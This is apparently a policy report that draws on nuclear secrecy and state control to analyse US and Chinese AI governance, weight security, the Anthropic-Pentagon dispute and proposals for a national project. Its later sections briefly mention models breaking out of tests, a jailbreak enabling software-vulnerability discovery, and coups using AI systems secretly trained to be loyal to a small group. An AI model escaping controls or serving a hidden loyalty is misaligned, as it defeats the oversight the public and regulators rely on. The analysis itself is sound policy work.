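After the war, officials had to decide what to keep secret from citizens who had never worked for the Army. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania who had worked on radar during the war and had no secrecy obligations to the Manhattan Project. In the autumn of 1945, they held seminars to try to figure out how the bomb was built.

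Congress created the category of Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, after news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had hardened opinion. The category covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", the production of fissionable material and its use for power. Such information is "born secret", meaning that it is secret from the moment it is created, even if its author has had no contact with the government, whereas an official has to classify ordinary secrets. Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021) calls this power constitutionally questionable and reports that the government last used it on privately generated information in 2001.

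The category still allowed openness when the government wanted it. To promote nuclear power in the 1950s, the Atomic Energy Commission declassified enough research to fill sixteen volumes for one Geneva conference and thirty-three for the next. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* describes the Cold War system as an attempt to separate dangerous information from the rest. Officials found this hard to do consistently, and the first report of a committee on declassification was classified.

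The law was tested in 1979, when *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland, a journalist who had worked out the principle of the hydrogen bomb from encyclopedias and other public sources. The government sued to stop publication, which more or less confirmed that Morland was right. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked the article, reasoning that freedom of speech is worth little to people killed by a hydrogen bomb. Then another newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) points out that the case ended without a ruling from any higher court, so nobody knows whether the Supreme Court would accept that information can be born secret.

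### What nuclear secrecy achieved

Wellerstein, who has probably studied nuclear secrecy longer than anyone, says he still doesn't know whether it works. He suspects that secrets matter less than people think, because a country that wants a bomb finds the material and the political will harder to get than the information.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who works on existential risk, doubts that secrecy would gain an AI project much time. As Hatz reports, Ord's 2022 study of the bomb's development describes how Soviet spies got past the security at Los Alamos. Ord argues that an AI project with equally strict security would also leak its key ideas, and that rivals would stay close behind. He therefore opposes leaving AI safety work until just before a breakthrough, because the leading project would have little time to do it.

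Wellerstein, however, thinks the spies sped up the Soviet bomb little, if at all. David Holloway, a leading historian of the Soviet project, judged that without them it could have produced a bomb by 1951 or 1952, rather than in 1949. These judgements don't contradict Ord's. The Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors after Fuchs handed over the design of the plutonium bomb, whereas a thief who copies a model's weights needs only enough chips to run them. Espionage could therefore matter more in AI than it did at Los Alamos, at least until the stolen model is out of date.

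Mark and Scher credit secrecy with some indirect success because only nine states have nuclear weapons and no terrorist group is known to have one. The scarcity of enriched uranium and plutonium explains this at least as well. In the 1960s, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. They produced a credible design in less than three years, but they had no plutonium to build the bomb.

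Some of the details were worth protecting. In the 1970s the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took designs for uranium centrifuges from a Dutch contractor to Pakistan, which built a bomb with their help. Khan's network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. The physics of centrifuges was already known, but drawings of a working machine saved years of trial and error.

Secrecy also harmed inventors, and Daniel Gross, who co-wrote the study of wartime research contracts, has measured the harm. During the Second World War the US patent office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications in fields such as radar, electronics, synthetic materials and cryptography. An order stopped the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or filing abroad. The government lifted nearly all the orders at the end of the war, so Gross could track the inventions and the firms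 afterwards. He compared technology classes where a firm had received orders with those where it had not.

Firms moved their patenting away from the affected classes, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. Secrecy also made it harder to sell the inventions, and fewer later inventions built on them. But the orders seem to have kept the technology out of public view. The orders ended just as the war did, so a fall in military demand could explain some of the shift, although Gross's comparisons reduce that problem. The civilian boom around wartime radar research came after most of the secrecy had ended, and a permanent ban on disclosure would probably have made it smaller.

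Historians disagree about how much secrecy harmed diplomacy. Two reviewers in the roundtable argue that trying to keep the bomb secret soured relations with Moscow and fed the Red Scare at home, and so helped create the hostile world that officials thought justified the secrecy. Rindzevičiūtė doubts that openness would have changed much, since Stalin was deeply suspicious and Soviet leaders had their own reasons for secrecy. Even if that is right, openness might have helped American democracy.

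### What the US government can classify

No American law makes AI research automatically secret as soon as it is created. The government has several narrower powers, most of which it can use only if it pays for the work or receives a request from someone.

| Legal power | What it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classification, under Executive Order 13526 (2009) | Information that the government owns, commissions or controls, if its release could damage national security | Research that a company does for itself |
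| Restricted Data, under the Atomic Energy Act | Nuclear weapons information, whoever produces it | AI methods in general |
| Secrecy orders, under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 | Inventions in patent applications, including private ones | Anything that nobody tries to patent |
| Export rules | Sending controlled technology abroad, or sharing it with foreign nationals in the United States | Published information and most basic university research |
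| Contracts and security clearances | People who accept government work or secrets | Everyone else |

A government that ran its own AI project, or paid a company to run one, could classify the results without any new law. This is partly why the Manhattan Project model appeals to security officials. OpenAI and Google, when working with private money, can choose whether to publish a training method. Restricted Data rules could still apply to them in one case, if a model derived a way to build a nuclear weapon and output it to a user.

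Several thousand invention secrecy orders are still in force at a time. They are a poor tool for AI because developers can avoid them by not applying for patents, and a company that wants to hide a training method from competitors already has reason to keep it as a trade secret. Export rules could be more effective. In January 2025, Biden's Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful models unless the weights were published. Trump's Commerce Department announced in May that it would scrap the rule. Export controls also affect hiring, because American laboratories employ many foreign researchers, and showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague can count as an export even in California.

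Congress could pass an Atomic Energy Act for AI, but the First Amendment would make parts of it hard to enforce. Mark and Scher, who want the government to have such powers, expect courts to protect the algorithms used in training, because people write, read and discuss them. They expect less protection for weights, which instruct a machine and mean nothing to a human reader. They rely on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about a researcher who wanted to publish an encryption program. The Ninth Circuit treated readable source code as speech, but not the machine-readable version. The decision isn't binding, and a developer could argue that a language model's whole function is to produce expression. The Supreme Court has never ruled on either question.

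A ban on publishing AI research would be a prior restraint, meaning it would stop speech before it happens. American courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the test was whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 the government could point to decades of hydrogen bomb tests. Mark and Scher saw no comparable demonstration of what AI could destroy as of September 2025. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 give government lawyers more evidence, but a hacked company can recover, which makes the damage harder to call irreparable.

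A licence requirement for releasing models would have a better chance in American courts than an attempt to suppress the research behind them. Mark and Scher think licensing could survive if the law set clear standards, required quick decisions, allowed appeals to a judge and made the government justify each refusal. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods, without requiring proof of an imminent attack. A restriction on releasing a model that helps people make biological weapons could rest on similar reasoning.

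### Secrecy at American laboratories

AI companies became secretive well before officials spoke of a second Manhattan Project. OpenAI withheld the size, design and training data of GPT-4 in March 2023, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was delaying some papers on generative AI by six months and making others harder to publish, so that competitors could not use them. Ordinary business reasons like these probably account for most of the secrecy around frontier AI.

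Fear of foreign spies has increased secrecy since then. In July 2025 the Financial Times described new security rules at OpenAI, which let only approved employees see or discuss certain projects and kept some technology on computers with no outside connection. It attributed the changes partly to OpenAI's suspicion that DeepSeek had copied its models by distillation. The limits on project access resemble Groves's compartmentalisation of the Manhattan Project. Google and OpenAI had also begun to vet staff and applicants more carefully by 2024.

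The informal standard for securing model weights comes from researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, who in 2024 listed 38 ways to steal weights and defined five levels of protection. The highest level is meant to withstand the most determined attacks by the most capable states, and the researchers thought no company could reach it without help from national security agencies. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it tightened its security by requiring more than one person to approve access to the weights and limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held them. The company said these measures were not designed to stop the most sophisticated state attackers or insiders.

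Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, consider this far too weak. They write that every frontier laboratory is "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (by the Chinese Communist Party) and that insiders told them states were regularly stealing model weights. They interviewed more than 100 people, but most of the sources for these claims are anonymous, and no public evidence confirms that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. The documented cases are more limited. In one, a Google engineer took confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while working with Chinese firms, and a jury convicted him in January 2026.

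Harris and Harris also worry that a large share of the researchers are Chinese nationals. The Manhattan Project faced a similar risk and mostly accepted it. Szilard came from Hungary and Enrico Fermi, who built the first reactor, came from Italy, both of which had sided with Germany. Of the two Los Alamos spies mentioned above, one was a German refugee and the other, Greenglass, was born in New York. Excluding scientists by nationality would have deprived the project of some of its best people and would not have kept Greenglass out.

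In October 2026, an engineer's alleged bugging of an OpenAI conference room became a national security story. On 30 September, the company's security staff had found a thumb-sized recorder, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television, in a room that executives used for leadership meetings and government briefings. The Justice Department arrested the engineer, a Saudi national with permanent US residence, on 9 October and charged him with illegally intercepting conversations. The Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) reports that similar devices sold for $24 on Amazon and that investigators recovered no files from the memory card. OpenAI said it had no sign that the engineer had improperly obtained weights, source code or customer data.

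The complaint does not allege spying. According to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, prosecutors said in a later filing that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried to recruit the engineer for an AI initiative. They suggested he might have wanted to help his own business, a foreign government or both. His lawyer said the allegations were out of character and objected to assumptions based on his nationality. On 19 October a judge ordered him held without bail as a flight risk, but no court had yet tested the allegations.

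Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the case showed "why winning the global super intelligence race is a national security prerogative". The case better supports checking conference rooms for recorders, because a larger lead over China would not have kept this one out and would have made the conversations more valuable to whoever was listening. Clayton was more careful in a later interview, reported by Asianet Newsable, in which he described commercial and state-sponsored espionage as realities without calling this case state-sponsored.

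The government itself has made little AI research secret, but it does run some classified tests. For example, to find out whether a model gives accurate help with nuclear weapons, a tester has to compare its answers with classified facts. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has done this with Anthropic's models since 2024, and President Biden's October 2024 memorandum ordered more classified testing for nuclear and cyber risks. Outsiders cannot check the results, so they have to trust the company and the agency.

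Developers have also restricted who can use certain models. In February 2026 OpenAI began asking people who want to do sensitive cyber work to verify their identity. In April Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in important software before attackers had a comparable model. The government had not ordered either company to restrict access. So far, rivalry between companies has done more than the nuclear framing to make AI research secret.

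### What China keeps secret

Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, but the state has grown more protective of the people who build them. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared travellers might reveal confidential information or be detained as bargaining chips. Those who did travel had to report their plans beforehand and describe their meetings afterwards. The Information, a technology news site, reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed over their passports. Both accounts relied on unnamed sources, and neither described a published rule, so the number of people affected is unclear.

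China's secrecy most resembles the Manhattan Project's in its effort to build the machines that make advanced chips. In December 2025 Reuters described a secret laboratory in Shenzhen that had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. These machines print the finest patterns on chips, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Former ASML engineers had helped to copy the technology. Some recruits worked under false names, and managers kept teams apart so that none would know what the others were doing. The prototype could generate the necessary light but had not yet produced a working chip. The government aimed to produce one in 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

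People involved told Reuters that this was China's Manhattan Project. The account again depends on anonymous sources, but it fits what is known about China's priorities. The machine is difficult to build, China cannot buy it, and a leak could help Washington cut off the parts. Secrecy is clearly useful in this case, but less so for a language model that a company wants the world to adopt.

### Weights, dangerous methods and failures

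Officials and companies use the word "security" for three practices that need different justifications: protecting weights from theft, withholding dangerous methods, and hiding risks or failures.

The case for protecting weights is strong. They are a specific file, so a company can guard them without stopping anyone from publishing research, and a thief who gets them also escapes the developer's safeguards against misuse. The nuclear record supports protecting them, because the Khan affair showed how much harm stolen working designs can do. It also suggests concentrating on insiders, since the spies at Los Alamos had permission to be there. Even good security helps for only a limited time, because open models soon catch up with closed ones.

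Withholding dangerous methods is harder to justify in general. Szilard had a good reason to do it, and so would a researcher today who found a simple way to make a model help with biological weapons. But Szilard needed everyone who could make the same measurements to agree, and AI has far more researchers than nuclear physics had in 1939. The Livermore experiment and the *Progressive* case suggest that capable people can rediscover an idea once they know it works. Hatz also cites Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the failure to bring the bomb under international control, as arguing that secrecy can damage an organisation's own deliberations and the trust that cooperation requires.

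The nuclear record supports withholding narrow technical details for a limited time, especially when the delay has a purpose. Computer security researchers already follow this custom when they find a flaw in a program, telling the maker privately and publishing after the maker has had time to fix it. Secrecy over whole fields of AI research, on the model of Restricted Data, would probably do the kinds of harm Gross found without keeping the ideas from a capable rival.

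Companies and governments have some good reasons to withhold information about a failure. A detailed report of how an AI system escaped its controls could help others repeat the escape. Early reports are also often wrong, and investigators may need time to find out what happened. These reasons can justify delaying publication, leaving out technical details or informing a regulator before the public, but not keeping the failure from everyone who could act on it.

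Almost nothing in the nuclear record supports hiding failures. Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues note that officials used secrecy to cover up inefficiency and malfunctions at nuclear sites, and that this did serious harm to people and the environment. This secrecy mainly kept information from workers and neighbours, who needed it to protect themselves. AI companies are also tempted to hide failures. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, and the public learned of it only the following year, from a newspaper. Harris and Harris want more secrecy about the technology itself, but they also report one researcher's claim that laboratories were trying to stop technical staff from talking to the government. After the November 2026 elections, the podcast host Rob Wiblin suggested that Congress should ask AI companies under oath whether they had left embarrassing safety tests unpublished.

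When an official declares AI vital to national survival, all three practices become easier to defend, including the one with the weakest case. Congress can guard against this by asking who each secret is meant to be kept from. A company has good reason to hide the location of its model weights from foreign intelligence services, but legislators and safety regulators need to know when a model has broken out of a test. Officials with security clearances can receive even the technical details without publishing them.

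## Who controls a technology that is declared vital?

After the bombing of Hiroshima, most politicians in Washington agreed that the US government should control atomic energy, but they disagreed about whether soldiers or civilians should be in charge. The War Department's plan, the May-Johnson bill, reached Congress in October 1945. It proposed a part-time commission on which serving officers could sit, and long prison sentences for anyone who broke its security rules. The House Military Affairs Committee held one day of hearings and added a second only after scientists protested. Many younger scientists from the Manhattan Project had disliked the secrecy General Groves imposed during the war and didn't want to live under it in peacetime, so they went to Washington to lobby against the bill.

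Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut proposed a civilian alternative that December, and President Truman supported it. McMahon's first draft gave the armed forces almost no say. After news broke of the Soviet spy ring in Canada, Senator Arthur Vandenberg won an amendment creating a military liaison committee, whose objections could reach the president. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946, and five civilian commissioners took over the Army's nuclear programme on 1 January 1947.

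Civilians gradually lost physical control of nuclear weapons. In 1948 Truman refused to give the military custody of the bombs, but by the early 1960s the armed forces held most of the stockpile.

### Public ownership and private contractors

Under the 1946 act, the government owned all fissile material and nearly every plant that could make it. James Newman and Byron Miller, who had helped draft the act, called this an island of socialism in a free-enterprise economy. The government decided what to make and owned the results, but the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) relied on contractors for most of the work and the know-how. It inherited around 38,000 contractor employees and only about 6,000 soldiers and civil servants. General Electric ran the reactors at Hanford, Union Carbide ran plants at Oak Ridge, and the University of California managed Los Alamos.

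Congress supervised the AEC through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine members from each chamber. The law required the AEC to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Both chambers sent their bills on atomic energy to the committee, so the AEC couldn't look for a friendlier one. The committee's members learned enough to challenge the commissioners, but they also became enthusiasts for nuclear technology. In 1949 McMahon, by then its chairman, pressed Truman to build the hydrogen bomb although most of the commissioners opposed it. Other members of Congress rarely had the information to argue with the committee, which did much of its work in secret. Congress abolished the committee in 1977.

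In 1954, a new Atomic Energy Act let private companies build and own reactors under licence from the AEC, which now had to regulate an industry it was also promoting. The government still owned the fuel and leased it to the companies until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964. Weapons remained government property. A similar division would be hard to draw for AI, because the same model can write a business letter and find a weakness in a bank's software.

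### Six degrees of state control

AI starts from the opposite position, since private companies already own the models, the data centres and most of the expertise. An American government that wants more control has six main options.

| Option | How it works | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Companies promise safeguards, and officials rely on publicity to hold them to it | None needed, though the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against promises that deceive customers |
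| Contracts | The government attaches conditions to what it buys | Procurement law |
| Licensing | A company needs permission to build, release or export a model | An act of Congress; for exports, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 |
| Compulsory orders | The president makes companies give government orders priority, or demands information from them | The Defense Production Act of 1950 |
| Equity stakes | The government acquires shares, sometimes with a veto over certain decisions | Spending laws such as the CHIPS Act of 2022, and Defense Production Act funds |
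| Nationalisation | The government takes over a company or its assets | A new act of Congress, with compensation under the Fifth Amendment |

The order is only a rough guide to severity. A contract can give officials a great deal of power over a company that depends on government business, while a small shareholding may give them almost none.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the latest set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological threats, and to keep them from hacking other systems. An internal team checks that this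 monitoring works, an outside auditor checks again, and an independent board committee oversees both.

Under the accord, the auditors report to the company's own board, not to a regulator. If they find that a model keeps breaking out of its tests, the directors will know, but the company has not promised to tell anyone else. The signatories agreed that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

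The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could expose them to antitrust liability. Crowell & Moring notes that private plaintiffs have already sued over an alleged agreement to "pace" AI development. A statute would remove that risk by imposing the same duties on every company. Congress is considering one, the FRONTIER Act, which includes many of the accord's principles. Illinois already requires safety audits.

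The nuclear framing probably did little to produce the accord. President Biden obtained similar promises from AI companies in 2023 without any talk of a second Manhattan Project, and treating AI as a matter of survival would normally lead to stronger measures than a one-page pledge.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. Lawful surveillance covers a lot. American agencies have bought phone location data from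 brokers without a warrant, for example, and AI could combine such records for far more people than human analysts could.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of what happened next. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military.

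Hegseth's two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Judge Rita Lin made this point when she ruled for the company on 27 August. The government's only written justification for its three actions was a four-page memorandum dated after two of them. By then the Pentagon had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude once it was running on military systems. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier, but found that it had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising the government.

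However, the Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and Anthropic had to challenge that designation in another court. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld it by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that differences in the laws' wording allowed the courts to reach opposite results. The law before Lin covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system, while the one before the appeals court, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" one. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation in this sense, even if Anthropic's motives were good, because the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does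 it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

The difference in wording explains only part of the disagreement. The appeals court also found that the Pentagon acted because of the contract dispute, not because of Anthropic's public statements, which is nearly the opposite of what Lin found.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now blacklist any contractor whose lawful restrictions it disliked. According to National Law Review, the ruling could reach ordinary commercial features, such as a software supplier's ability to send updates or cut off a customer who hasn't paid. The ruling's immediate effect is limited to Anthropic's products in Defense Department work, and it doesn't bar other agencies from using them.

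The Pentagon's supporters have a reasonable concern about dependence. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the armed forces face when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander can't plan operations that depend on a system that might refuse an order. But the Pentagon could have addressed this concern by ending the contract, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier.

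On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the judges to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

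It is hard to say how much the nuclear framing contributed to the dispute. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and a customer in that position usually buys elsewhere. Blacklisting the company was instead an exceptional measure of the kind that securitisation theory predicts. But Trump also attacked Anthropic in his post as a "radical left, woke company", so political hostility explains at least some of it. National security clearly mattered in court. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, when the D.C. Circuit declined in April to suspend the designation, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the Pentagon's supply of AI during an active military conflict.

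### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used a different power, an export control directive, to suspend access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone rather than sort its customers by nationality. This was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

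The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, that might let people use Fable 5 to find weaknesses in software. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports Anthropic's response that the letter didn't explain the concern in detail, that the flaws it had seen were minor, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic added that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop all new frontier models. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders could not judge its claim without seeing the government's evidence.

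Export law is a poor substitute for a licensing system. Officials were able to act within hours, which would be valuable in a real emergency, but the company received no hearing or detailed written explanation beforehand. The directive also sorted users by nationality, although an American criminal can misuse a jailbroken model as easily as a foreign one. A licensing law could let officials suspend a dangerous model immediately but require them to justify the decision to a judge soon afterwards.

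### Compulsory orders, shares and seizure

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War so that the president could put military orders ahead of civilian ones. The act also lets the government collect information from industry, and Biden used that power in a 2023 executive order to make AI developers report on their largest training runs. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

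It is doubtful that the act could have forced Anthropic to change its terms. The regulations let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms, and that a Claude retrained to accept every lawful task would be a different product. The government would have replied that it was ordering the same software without a few clauses. No court has decided the question, because Hegseth chose to blacklist Anthropic instead of using the act.

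Owning shares gives the government influence inside a company. The Trump administration took its stake in Intel mostly in exchange for grants, and in July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which mines rare earths. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel that year, the administration demanded a "golden share", which lets the president block decisions such as moving the headquarters. It could demand this because a foreign takeover needs the government's approval on security grounds. OpenAI and Anthropic have no foreign buyer, so the government would have to offer them something in return for a stake, such as money, land or electricity.

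A US president can't nationalise a company without authority from Congress. In 1952 Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no such authority. The government would also have to pay for the company. The D.C. Circuit noted reports that Anthropic's valuation had risen above $900 billion, so buying it at its market price would cost about as much as the United States spends on defence in a year. The government would then own the weights and data centres, but it still might not get what it wanted because researchers could leave.

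### The arguments over a single national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known case for a state-led project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicts that the US government will take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, probably by partnering with companies and cloud providers rather than seizing them outright. He argues that no start-up can protect such a system from Chinese spies, and that no private chief executive should control a system that might be able to overthrow a government. He prefers a military chain of command because the military operates under a constitution and courts and has long experience handling dangerous weapons.

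*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris) also relies heavily on the threat from spies. Its strongest argument is that better security would need help from intelligence agencies, which can detect state attacks that a company would miss. But this supports government help with security more than government ownership. The agencies could guard several private laboratories, much as the government has long set security rules for defence contractors.

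In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, tentatively conclude that merging the American projects would do more harm than good, mainly because it would put so much power in so few hands. They accept that a merger would end the race between those projects. They also think a single project could be better protected, but that it would be a more attractive target and might alarm China into racing harder.

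Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden develop this concern in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone seizing power has so far needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep working, and some of them could refuse. If AI systems can do those jobs, a leader may need far fewer willing people. The danger is greatest when one small group has exclusive access to the best systems, or can secretly train them to be loyal to itself. A single national project would give its leaders both opportunities. With several competing projects, someone outside the group would be more likely to have an equally capable model and be able to detect a plot.

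Open models reduce this danger somewhat, because outsiders would have similar software within months. They wouldn't have the same computing power, though, and a few months might be long enough for a coup.

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, opposes state control on economic grounds. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) he argues that people should be free to try new technologies without official permission, because nobody can predict which experiments will succeed. A national project would have to choose a few methods, and its managers would have little reason to admit that they had chosen badly. The Manhattan Project avoided this by paying for several methods at once, but its managers knew exactly what they were trying to make. Thierer's argument is stronger for ordinary uses of AI than for a system whose failure could harm people who never agreed to the experiment.

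Spencer Ackerman, a journalist and longtime critic of the American security agencies, has made a case for nationalisation that doesn't depend on a race with China. Companies trained their models on the public's writing and built on decades of publicly funded research, and voters can't remove their chief executives. But the effect of nationalisation would depend largely on which part of the state owned the companies. A civilian body with published accounts could make them more answerable to the public, while Pentagon ownership would remove the few restrictions that Anthropic tried to keep.

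A company's refusal is a weak protection, since the Pentagon can turn to a competitor, but this refusal did at least make the disagreement public. Under a single state project, the same objection would probably have come from an employee with a security clearance, who could go to prison for disclosing it.

### Security agencies as overseers

Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of his new Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. The other leaders are the chairman of the FTC, the head of the federal personnel office and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who wrote the memorandum against Anthropic. According to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*, the force answers to Trump and his chief of staff and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

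The force is not a regulator. Officials cited in a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* summarises, say it will leave industry with the main responsibility for managing risk. Under its charter, the force is to review how the government learns of hacks and other incidents, and to recommend improvements under existing law. Clayton told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". An official who starts from that belief will find it hard to recommend anything that slows American companies down.

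The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that the task force coordinates criminal and civil cases against foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters who misuse AI. It also absorbed a group that the department had set up in January to challenge state AI laws, so it will also oppose some of the states' attempts to regulate AI. On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance that prosecutors will use to judge compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. Prosecutors often treat a company with a sound programme more leniently, so the guidance gives companies a reason to keep good internal controls.

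When the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it before they open an AI investigation and again before they bring charges. The notice can prevent two offices from pursuing the same case, but it also gives political appointees an early chance to stop a case against a company the White House favours.

Security agencies have advantages as overseers. They hold the classified information needed to judge whether a model's advice on weapons is accurate, and they know how foreign spies work. Companies assess their own models under pressure from investors, and few civilian regulators have staff with the right clearances. The military can also maintain high safety standards. The US Navy has run reactors at sea since 1955 without a reactor accident.

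The Navy's sailors live beside its nuclear reactors, so the service suffers from its own mistakes. But when an intelligence agency misuses surveillance, the harm falls on people outside it, who may never find out. In the mid-1970s, a Senate committee led by Frank Church found that the National Security Agency had spent decades collecting Americans' international telegrams, and that the FBI had tried to disrupt lawful political groups. Both agencies cited national security, and neither stopped on its own.

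The Pentagon had a similar conflict of interest in its dispute with Anthropic. As a customer that wanted fewer restrictions, it was a bad judge of whether they were necessary. Anthropic was not neutral either, but it could only decline to sell, while the Pentagon could try to cut it off from every defence contractor in the country.

Security agencies are therefore well suited to testing models for classified dangers and protecting weights from spies. But the evidence doesn't support letting them decide alone which models are safe or how the state may use them. A civilian regulator could use the agencies' test results to decide which models are safe, and Congress could set limits on how the state uses them.

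### What the new Congress could inspect

Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 elections, and Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that they will investigate AI companies. The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. If the Super Intelligence Force's 120-day deadline runs from Trump's announcement, its report is due around 1 February, early enough to shape the first hearings.

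Congressional committees could subpoena the audit reports that companies receive under the accord, the evidence behind the Fable 5 directive and the Pentagon's AI contracts. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include an "any lawful use" clause in all its contracts for AI services, so Congress could ask which surveillance and weapons programmes now rely on that clause. It could also find out whether the Justice Department's notification system has delayed or ended any case against an AI company.

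Companies are easier for Congress to investigate than the White House is. A company that ignores a subpoena risks prosecution or a lawsuit, and it also needs Congress's goodwill. The administration can claim executive privilege, classify documents or wait, since a court fight over a subpoena can outlast a two-year Congress. Intelligence committees can see much of the secret material but usually can't tell the public, or even most of their colleagues, what they learn.

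Congress has no equivalent of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy for AI. Responsibility is spread across the committees for the armed forces, intelligence, commerce, the courts and spending, and an agency can brief the one it finds most sympathetic. The House and Senate could create a joint committee without the president's signature, but a legal duty on agencies to keep it informed would need a statute. They should also rotate its members and hold most hearings in public, so that it doesn't become dominated by enthusiasts for the technology, as the original did.

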